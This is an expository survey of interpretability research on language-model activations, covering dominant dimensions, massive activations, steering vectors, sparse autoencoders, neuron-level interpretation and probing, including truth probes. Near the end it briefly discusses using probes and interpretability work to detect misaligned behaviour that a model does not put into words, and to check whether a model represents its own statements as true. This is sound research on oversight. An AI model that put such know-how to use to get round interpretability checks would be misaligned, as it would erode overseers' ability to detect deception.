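The narrow cone in transformers is mostly an offset along a few coordinates. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180 while the others stay close to zero. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted that coordinate, the new cosine similarities accounted for only 3% of the variance in the old ones.

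They then set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect, so comparing activations by cosine in these layers mostly measured differences that mattered little to the model's predictions. The values of these dimensions depended largely on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text.

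Centring still leaves cosines distorted if a dominant dimension also varies a lot. Suppose "banana" and "treaty" both had 14 as their first number instead of 10. After centring they would be (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.94. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 4 and the others 1, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the cosine drops to 0.5. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this full standardisation brought cosines closer to human judgments in almost every layer of the four models, while centring alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. In their tests, Mu and Viswanath's method generally helped but did little for the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

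### Massive activations

Larger models contain even more extreme values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, ran short sentences through LLaMA2-7B and found that at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a middle layer were enormous, the largest about 10,000 times the median. These large values always occurred in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

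When Sun and colleagues set these four numbers to zero, the model's average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing each number with its average over many texts didn't change accuracy. The model therefore depends on these numbers, even though they carry almost no information about the input. Later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that have them, which adds nearly the same vector at every position. When the team trained GPT-2 models with an explicit constant for this purpose, the models developed no massive activations.

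The size of an activation is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's predictions depend on it. Timkey and van Schijndel's dominant dimensions hardly affected predictions, while Sun's massive activations were indispensable, though the two teams intervened at opposite ends of the network. Sun and colleagues discuss Timkey and van Schijndel's result as earlier work, but they don't discuss the common components of word vectors. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the onset of massive activations to a single number in the input to one feed-forward network.

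The distortion varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models like Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two directions can account for over half the variance in the middle layers, while in models like Llama-3-8B it takes hundreds.

### Centring a steering vector

A difference of means cancels whatever both groups share. But sometimes a researcher has examples of what they want, such as fantasy stories, and no natural opposite. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) dealt with this case in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. They treated each activation as

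x = αf + b + noise

where f is the vector for fantasy and b is a component that all text shares. Averaging over many stories removes the noise but leaves b, so they subtracted the average activation for general text.

The tokens with the largest dot products with a vector indicate what it contains. In GPT-2-XL, the uncentred vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sport all gave the same five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "mystical", and sport gave "victorious" and "triumph".

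Centring also helped with vectors meant to make GPT-J perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly because of large gains on capitals and on translation into French. Centring didn't help at every layer, and the degree of anisotropy didn't predict which layers would benefit. Jorgensen and colleagues write that Mu and Viswanath's work "directly inspires" their method. A correction for word vectors thus carried over to steering within about six years.

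The choice of what to subtract still matters. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, made vectors for 20 emotions by subtracting one neutral average from the average for each emotion. The cosine between opposite emotions was not negative in any model, and the lowest for happy and sad was 0.32. Jeong cites Ethayarajh and compares the emotion vectors with a baseline from neutral sentences, whose average cosine ranged from 0.69 to 0.99 in four models. In the two models with both figures, the emotion vectors had cosines well below the baseline, which Jeong took as evidence of real emotional structure. But if the baseline uses raw activations, this test is too easy to pass, because subtracting the neutral average already removes most of what makes the sentences alike.

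Subtracting the same average from everything also creates some similarity of its own. Let a and b be what is distinctive about two emotion averages, and n what is distinctive about the neutral one. If the three are equally long and at right angles to each other, then

cos(a − n, b − n) = |n|² / (|a|² + |n|²) = 1/2

Two unrelated vectors have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain −n. One of Jeong's methods used three passages for each emotion and three neutral ones, so n could well be about as large as a and b. A larger neutral sample makes n smaller. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) subtracts the average vector for 100 ordinary words from each of 500 concept vectors, and the average cosine between the resulting vectors is only 0.03.

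### How hard to push

A given steering strength also changes small activations proportionally more than large ones. At the layers examined in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the average activation had a length of 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. An added vector of length 10 would be 29% as long as the average Llama activation but only 0.6% as long as the average Qwen activation.

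Steering different models with the same raw coefficient can produce a spurious trend. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) did this with Qwen3 models of five sizes, steering them towards concepts such as Paris. The effect grew steadily with model size, which suggested that larger models were easier to steer. But the added vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's, with no clear relation to model size. When they matched the relative strengths and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength, steering still worked at every size, but the trend was no longer significant, though the data were still compatible with a moderate increase. The raw coefficients weren't the only cause of the trend, since a stricter measure of success removed it even when they were used.

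A common solution is to set the strength as a fraction of each activation's own length, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does:

new h = h + α |h| v / |v|

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) instead measures strength in multiples of the difference between the two groups' means. In that model, the differences had lengths of 33 to 59, and the activations had lengths of 244 to 391. Adding a vector as long as the activation would move the activation about seven times as far as the difference between the groups' means.

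Dominant dimensions are a reason to prefer the second unit. The vector for "banana", (10, 1, 0), has a length of about 10, nearly all of it from the shared component. A push of 10% of that length along the second coordinate doubles that coordinate, which marks it as a fruit. The average length also depends on which tokens a researcher includes. In the Qwen model from *Steering grids*, it was 1,577 over the prompt, including its formatting tokens, but about 840 over the text the model wrote. A push of 1,000 is 63% of the prompt average and 119% of the average for the model's text.

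### What a cosine between two steering vectors shows

Researchers often compare steering vectors by cosine similarity to find out whether two concepts, prompts or kinds of data share a representation. The comparison can be informative. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate both text and images, and extracted one vector from each medium for concepts such as happiness. The more closely a concept's two vectors aligned, the better each tended to steer generation in the other medium.

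To interpret such a cosine, we need to know the typical cosine between unrelated vectors. The usual baseline is random vectors in d dimensions, whose cosines average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this scale, on which anything above 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero. But the formula assumes that vectors vary equally in all directions. If nearly all the variation lies in k directions, the standard deviation is about 1/√k, or 0.5 when k = 4. Relying on 1/√d alone overlooks a known limitation, since Ethayarajh had proposed in 2019 that the baseline be taken from real activations. For steering vectors, researchers could estimate this baseline by repeatedly dividing the same activations into two random groups, subtracting one group's mean from the other's, and measuring how similar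 the resulting vectors are.

A similarity score is easier to interpret if we also know how similar two vectors for the same concept are. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) tests this in a speech model, using recordings of ten speakers. When the same people supplied the examples for two emotions, about a third of the apparent similarity came from their voices. When the speakers were split into two halves, the anger vector from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the other half's anger vector and 0.60 with its surprise vector. Anger was therefore almost as similar to surprise as to itself, which the 0.60 alone would not show. Sadness was much more distinct, with a cosine to itself 0.58 higher than to any other emotion. These margins between same-emotion and different-emotion similarity separated the emotions that steered speech to the intended target from those that didn't.

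Comparisons across layers are even harder. In four models, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) finds that vectors for the same concept have a cosine of about 0.5 when taken two layers apart, and close to the random level when taken eight layers apart. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors*, by contrast, treats vectors from different layers as comparable and reports cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 between layers as far apart as 12 and 41 in Gemma-3 12B. Some directions may persist across more layers in that model. A few dominant dimensions could also produce the high cosines, and recomputing the cosines without those dimensions would show whether they do.

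Even a trustworthy cosine doesn't show whether two vectors have the same effect. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the same study found cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between vectors that had no effect on behaviour. Vectors with low cosines can also have similar effects. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, and they steered about equally well despite pointing in clearly different directions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors to make a model treat a codename such as "City 12345" as London, and vectors trained from different random starting points had low cosines with each other. The cosine weights all directions equally, but the model's later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Park's causal inner product corrects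 for this only at the model's output.

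## Splitting ambiguous vectors: word senses and sparse autoencoders

Comparing two words by the cosine similarity of their vectors works best when each vector has one meaning, but word2vec gives each word a single vector even if the word is polysemous (has several meanings). "Tie", for example, can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, so its vector has to be close to those of "blouse", "scoreline" and "wires".

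The usual remedy was to group the occurrences of "tie" by their neighbouring words and learn a separate vector for each group. Arora, Li and colleagues, the Princeton team behind the random-walk model of text, argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016; journal version 2018) that ordinary word vectors already contain the separate senses, added together.

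### Why the senses add up

In a slightly modified version of the random-walk model, the team proved that

v_w ≈ A × (average context of w)

The average context of w comes from averaging the vectors of the words in a window of text around each occurrence of w, then averaging over all the windows. The matrix A is the same for every word.

Now imagine that someone labels every "tie" in the text as either tie₁ (clothing) or tie₂ (a drawn match), and that three quarters of them are tie₁. Three quarters of the windows are then about clothing, so

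v_tie ≈ ¾ v_tie₁ + ¼ v_tie₂

Each sense counts in proportion to how often the word has it.

Arora's team fitted the matrix A on two thirds of the vocabulary and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the remaining words from their contexts. The predictions had an average cosine of at least 0.94 with the real vectors, compared with about 0.58 without A. The matrix shrinks the directions of very common words like "with" and "the", so its effect partly overlaps with that of Mu and Viswanath's deletion of dominant directions.

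To test the sum itself, the team created ambiguous words with known senses. They picked two words at random, replaced every occurrence of either with one invented word, and trained a vector for it. The theory predicts this vector from those of the two original words. For GloVe, the average cosine between the predicted and trained vectors was 0.91 with up to 1,000 such pairs. It was still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

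These scores are less impressive if one word in a pair is much more common than the other. Suppose it is ten times as common, and the two vectors are equally long and at right angles. The weights are then 10/11 and 1/11, and the predicted sum has a cosine of 0.995 with the common word's vector, so a training method that ignored the rarer word would still score high. Random pairs often differ this much in frequency, and the published table doesn't include scores for the common word's vector alone.

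### Two thousand shared directions

Knowing that a vector is a sum isn't enough to identify its parts. If "tie" were (4.5, 1), it could be ¾ (6, 0) + ¼ (0, 4), ½ (8, 1) + ½ (1, 1), or infinitely many other sums.

Other words narrow down the options. The clothing sense of "tie" should point in roughly the same direction as "blouse" and "trousers", and the sporting sense in the same direction as "goalless". So Arora's team looked for one list of directions d₁, d₂, … that could serve the whole vocabulary:

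v_w = z_w1 d₁ + z_w2 d₂ + … + error

Each word can have at most five nonzero coefficients z. A program alternates between adjusting the coefficients and adjusting the directions until the errors are small. This is sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to model vision.

With 300-dimensional vectors from Wikipedia, about 2,000 directions worked best. The words nearest to one of them were "instagram", "twitter" and "facebook". The five directions for "tie" had these nearest words:

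- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The opera direction is a mistake, and the last one or two directions were often wrong for other words too. Two of the five are about sport, so the directions don't match dictionary senses one-to-one.

The team chose 2,000 directions by running the program from several random starting points. A large fraction of the directions in one run had a very close match in another, so merging the two lists produced a list of about the same size. Allowing more than five directions per word mostly added directions with coefficients too small to tell from noise.

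The main sense test used 200 ambiguous words and represented each of their 704 senses by eight related words. One sense of "bat" was "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". The program received a word with 20 possible senses, some of them belonging to other words, and picked four. About 65% of its picks were right, and it found 75% of the true senses, similar to the results of graduate students who weren't native speakers. On an established test that groups texts by the sense of a word, the method beat two earlier systems that learned a separate vector for each sense. Compared with a third system, it scored higher on one measure and lower on the other, depending on the number of groups.

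### Other sparse codes for words

Murphy and colleagues had already learned sparse word vectors directly from text statistics in 2012. They wanted the words with the highest values in each coordinate to form a recognisable group. In Arora's test of 20 senses, these vectors scored 25 points lower on precision and 28 lower on recall than Arora's own method. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues started from finished vectors and rewrote each one as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Arora and colleagues cite both papers and credit Faruqui's as an inspiration. They added the explanation of the sum and used the directions to separate senses.

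In 2018 Subramanian and colleagues did the same kind of rewriting with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that turned a GloVe or word2vec vector into a sparse list of 1,000 numbers, then rebuilt the original vector from the list. The method became well known in language models five years later.

These researchers checked their coordinates with a test called word intrusion. A person sees the top words for one coordinate plus one word that doesn't belong, and tries to spot the intruder. Researchers now usually run a similar test with a language model, which describes a feature from examples and then predicts where else it will occur.

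### From words to activations

A transformer can separate the senses of "tie" by context, but its activations must represent much more than one word's meaning. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to BERT's activations. They cited Arora's finding that word vectors split into sparse sums of directions, and proposed that activations do too. One direction they found was for the verb "left", as in leaving a room. In the input layer it also responded to other uses of the word, but a few layers later it responded almost only to the verb.

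A year later, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic asked why a network would store features as overlapping sums. Their paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*, offers an explanation of polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the original list.

The simplest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one number h to store them in:

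h = x₁ − x₂

To recover x₁ and x₂, the network estimates x₁ as h if h is positive and x₂ as −h if h is negative, and sets the other feature to zero. This is exact when at most one feature is present, but if both are present at equal strength, h is zero and both are lost. If each feature occurs independently in half of all inputs, they occur together in a quarter of them, but if each occurs in 5%, the overlap is only 0.25%. Consistent with this, Elhage's networks represented only the most important features when features were common, and more features than they had dimensions when features were rare.

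Features mix in Elhage's networks because there are too few dimensions, and the mixing disappears when there are enough. Arora's sums have a different cause. The vector for "tie" mixes the word's senses because the training program receives the same symbol for all of them, so extra dimensions wouldn't separate them. The mixture in "tie" is also fixed, whereas the features in an activation change with the text.

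Polysemanticity doesn't require superposition either. Suppose a space with two neurons contains two features at right angles to each other, each at 45 degrees to both neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, although there are as many dimensions as features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways a neuron can respond to several things without superposition.

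In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer and split the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features for things such as DNA sequences and legal language. A human rater scored how well a description fitted each neuron or feature, out of 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The same year Cunningham and colleagues did similar work on the Pythia models, which have more layers.

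The two objectives are very close. Arora's program minimises

Σ_w |v_w − Σ_j z_wj d_j|², with at most five non-zero z for each word

A standard sparse autoencoder minimises the average, over many activations x, of

|x − Σ_j z_j d_j|² + λ Σ_j |z_j|, where z = ReLU(Ex + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The matrix E and the constants b, together called the encoder, calculate all the coefficients in one step, whereas Arora's program searches for them word by word. The penalty λ replaces the limit of five. Some newer autoencoders, called TopK, use a fixed limit again.

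The encoder made it practical to process billions of activations, though Subramanian's team had used one before. The source of the vectors, the scale, and the tests that followed were new in 2023. Both teams changed features inside a running model and measured the effect on its output, which nobody could do with the vector for "tie" alone.

### Polysemy under other names

The idea that vectors with several meanings are sums has carried over. Yun and Bricken both cite Arora, and Elhage's team calls Arora's work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that it knows of. Cunningham's paper cites Yun's as one of the few earlier attempts on trained models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) still cites Arora alongside Elhage for superposition.

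In 2025, Paulo and Belrose applied Arora's check with different random starts to large sparse autoencoders. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, shared only around 30% of their features. If the features were simply the model's own parts, two runs should agree much better.

Casper thought the older term "entanglement" described largely the same problem. The term comes from research on networks that learn a separate coordinate for each factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or position. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can do this without labels unless it makes assumptions about the data or the model. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few features are present at a time, but whether this is true of activations has to be tested.

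In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the measures from that research to language models. They generated sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and controlled how strongly the properties were correlated. They then examined features from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

Most features responded to only one property, as they should. But each property was spread over many features, and a classifier kept improving substantially until it used at least ten. Steering with a single feature generally changed several properties at once, even when the autoencoder had been trained on sentences in which the properties were unrelated.

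Each feature has two vectors, so it can detect one thing and change others. The encoder's vector determines when the feature is active, and d_j determines what happens when you add it. Park's example of gender and French showed the same difference between a good probe and a good steering vector. Researchers usually label a feature by measuring what it responds to, but that doesn't show what adding d_j will do.

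When two properties correlated above 0.5 in the training sentences, most methods got worse at telling them apart, including probes trained on labels. White's 2016 smile vector similarly mixed smiling with gender.

### Do trained features beat random ones?

Researchers mostly judge an autoencoder by how well it rebuilds activations and how easily people or models can describe its features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good scores mean that the autoencoder has found the right directions. They began with artificial activations built from directions they already knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200.

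When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs accounted for about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only 3 out of 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

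For real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov's team therefore compared normal autoencoders with crippled ones. In one version, the directions d_j were random and never changed. In another, they could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder's vectors were random and fixed. On a scale where 1 is best, the crippled versions came close to the normal ones:

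| Test | Crippled | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Matching descriptions to features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts in the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is good evidence against the tests but weaker evidence against autoencoders, because each restricted version still learned a lot. With random d_j, for example, the encoder could learn when each feature should be active, and the second and third tests depend mostly on that. The limit of 0.8 also lets a direction align with a useful one much more closely than chance would. Adding 0.8 times the random unit vector to 0.6 times a useful unit vector at right angles to it gives a vector that satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the useful direction. Two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

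Korznikov therefore concludes that passing the tests doesn't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The linguists had shown something similar about analogy scores ten years earlier with their "only b" baseline.

In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features with ordinary methods rather than random baselines. They built classifiers from small numbers of features for 113 yes-or-no properties and chose conditions in which clean concepts should help, such as few training examples or wrong labels. The feature-based classifiers did better on some datasets. But when the team used a validation set to choose the best method for each property, adding autoencoders to the candidates brought no consistent gain.

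The features also leave out part of what the model uses. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them typically makes the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq argued that papers made this drop in performance look small by reporting it on a linear scale.

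Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on autoencoders, basically agreed but said accurate reconstruction isn't the only goal. He proposed also measuring how well people can explain when a feature is active. Neel Nanda thought researchers didn't yet know how to evaluate autoencoders, but guessed that they could be useful anyway.

Peng and colleagues made a better defence in 2025, arguing that autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown concepts and that poor results on known ones don't count against this use. Probes need labelled examples, so they find only what someone has thought to look for. Mueller's team found that labelled methods did much better, and recommends them when you know the concept in advance. This division of labour seems right to me, but it requires a different test, such as whether an autoencoder leads researchers to something that another method then confirms. In June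 2026 researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program were still developing new kinds of autoencoder and describing them as a valuable tool.

### Back to single neurons

Autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret, but several teams disputed that view in 2026. Aryaman Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that explanations built from neurons needed no more parts than those built from autoencoder features.

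In October Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the original Circuits articles, took back some of their best-known evidence. One neuron in an image classifier was famous for responding to both cats and cars, but he now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons which seem to mix unrelated things started with one meaning and spread to neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

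He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job. In 2023, his project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations you include and on what you count as one job.

A neuron also has an input side and an output side, and the two can give different impressions. The output of a feed-forward network is

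Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

where h_j is the activation of neuron j and w_j its column of the matrix W. However many different texts activate a neuron, it can only add a multiple of the same vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore looked at what neurons add. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These have nothing in common until you see that the neuron promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist.

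In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. More than 1% of neurons may still have several uses, since a neuron can add one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

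Clean neurons are compatible with superposition. The formula for Wh has the same form as a sparse code, with the model's own columns w_j in place of the learned directions d_j. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer but adds their outputs in only 4,096 dimensions. Even if every column stood for a single concept, the activations would store more concepts than they have dimensions, and the columns couldn't all be at right angles. Using the model's own columns avoids training a second network to find the directions.

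Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at Goodfire, tested how many neurons matter at once. They set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the parts of the network that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B selects for each token. The loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, because a description like "places in Colorado" would do well even if the neuron responded to just one town.

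inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first measurement on 23 models. With the same allowance of 2.9%, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear description, an explanation of one token with 286,000 parts isn't something a person can read.

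There is contrary evidence on the descriptions too. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the main directions of variation gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons. This result may not apply to newer networks, since Cammarata blames much of the apparent mess in early image classifiers on their design. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) connects different concepts to different ranges of a single neuron's activation. Editing only the relevant range damaged other concepts less than switching the neuron off.

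Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Cammarata did present the essay as a working hypothesis, and the later papers have given it some support, mainly for strong activations.

Neurons have also begun to prove useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text without training. These neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much like autoencoder features in Mueller's comparison.

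Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularise autoencoders, has since changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on breaking models into interpretable components, and now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

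## Reading a direction: probes and their controls

A linear probe is the simplest tool for detecting information that doesn't appear in a model's output, and it is older than the transformer. In 2015, Köhn trained linear classifiers to read properties such as part of speech, gender and tense from word vectors, and Gupta and colleagues did the same for attributes of countries and cities. A year later, two teams in language research and one in computer vision independently applied the method to the hidden layers of neural networks. Alain and Bengio, the vision team, compared probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many points in a network at once. By 2018, Conneau and colleagues were testing sentence vectors for a range of properties, from sentence length to the tense of the main verb.

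Unlike a thermometer, a probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned about the labels as well as what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, preferred to compare probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials.

### Untrained networks

One check is to probe an untrained network. Conneau's team found that untrained recurrent networks did better than many trained ones on several tests, including identifying which words a sentence contained.

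Zhang and Bowman (2018) looked into why in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained recurrent networks on four tasks, including translation and predicting the next word, then trained probes to read grammatical tags from the activations. With all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, probes on an untrained network came within 3 percentage points of probes on the best trained one for parts of speech. They came within 8 points on a much finer set of 1,327 tags, which describe how each word combines with its neighbours.

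An untrained network's random weights scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a large probe can learn to recognise the words from the scrambled vector and memorise their tags. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to name a neighbouring word, and the untrained network beat every trained one. They also cut the probe's training data to 1%, which left too few examples for it to memorise the tags. The best trained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer tags, while the untrained network fell below all the trained ones and below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag.

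### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang measured memorisation directly. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it fixed, so that every "cat" might count as an adverb and every "quickly" as a noun, whatever the sentence. No network has learned these labels from text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

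selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

They probed the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, with these results in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task, but it could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, it did slightly better on the random version than on the real one. Its mistakes suggest that it was combining clues itself. It often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, apparently because of the final s. The linear probe made this error much less often.

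Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A part-of-speech probe on ELMo's second layer reached 96.6% accuracy, below the first layer and barely above the 96.3% for an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors. But the second layer's selectivity was the highest of the three, at 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on the part of speech.

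One weakness of selectivity is that a good score on random labels isn't entirely due to the probe. The random label depends only on the word, and the vector contains information about the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after finding that a probe which works through a prompt scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests pointed the other way. A control task therefore gives an upper limit on how much of a probe's score memorisation explains.

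### Present but not used

Even a perfectly selective probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information it detects. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for sentiment and one for tense, and the later layers calculate the answer from the first number alone. A probe with weights (0, 1) reads the tense without error, but you could replace the second number with anything and the model's answer would stay the same.

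Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created this situation on purpose. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense can't help with this task because it never varies. They did the same with sentences whose subjects were all singular, and with singular objects. For comparison, they trained networks on ordinary data of the same size. Probes of one of these networks were right in these percentages of cases, where guessing would give 50:

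| Training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Property held constant | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |

Ravichander and colleagues found that probes did practically as well when the property was useless for the model's task. The probes can't have done this by memorising words, because the test sentences used different verbs and nouns from those in the probes' training set. Ravichander and colleagues took this precaution from Hewitt and Liang.

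Much of the information came from the GloVe word vectors the networks started with, which already encode tense. When a network started with random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. In artificial tasks, the networks also encoded properties that varied at random with respect to the task.

Belinkov, a co-author of this study, published a review of probing in 2022. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, cite it and Hewitt and Liang to support the point that a probe's high accuracy doesn't imply that the model relies on the property. The probe may be detecting something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech, or later layers may not use the information it finds. Low accuracy isn't conclusive either, since the probe may be too simple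 to read the information. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which researchers can then test by intervening, for example by removing what the probe found and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

### A truth probe without labels

Researchers concerned with AI safety took up probes to find out whether a model represents its own statements as true or false. Labels are a problem here, because people may not know the right answers to the questions that matter most. In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, the label-free method that Casper described as a probe under another name. It turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. If the probe gives them the probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, training minimises

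(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from assigning a probability of one half to both. Burns's team also centred the activations for the yes and no statements separately, to stop the probe from simply detecting which answer a statement contained.

The loss is zero whenever one statement of each pair gets 1 and the other gets 0. Truth satisfies this condition, but so does any other property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair, such as "agrees with what Alice thinks" if Alice has an opinion on every question. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2023 that any yes-or-no feature of the questions gives a probe with the lowest possible loss. A linear probe can't represent every such feature, but the loss doesn't favor truth among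 those it can represent. When they added a character's opinion to the prompt, the method often recovered the opinion instead of the answer. When they ended each prompt with one of two irrelevant words, it often learned which word was there.

Levinstein and Herrmann had objected earlier that such a probe might track something like what most people believe. They also found that truth probes, including ones trained with labels, failed to transfer from plain statements to negated ones, even though a probe that recognises "Paris is in France" as true should also recognise "Paris is not in France" as false.

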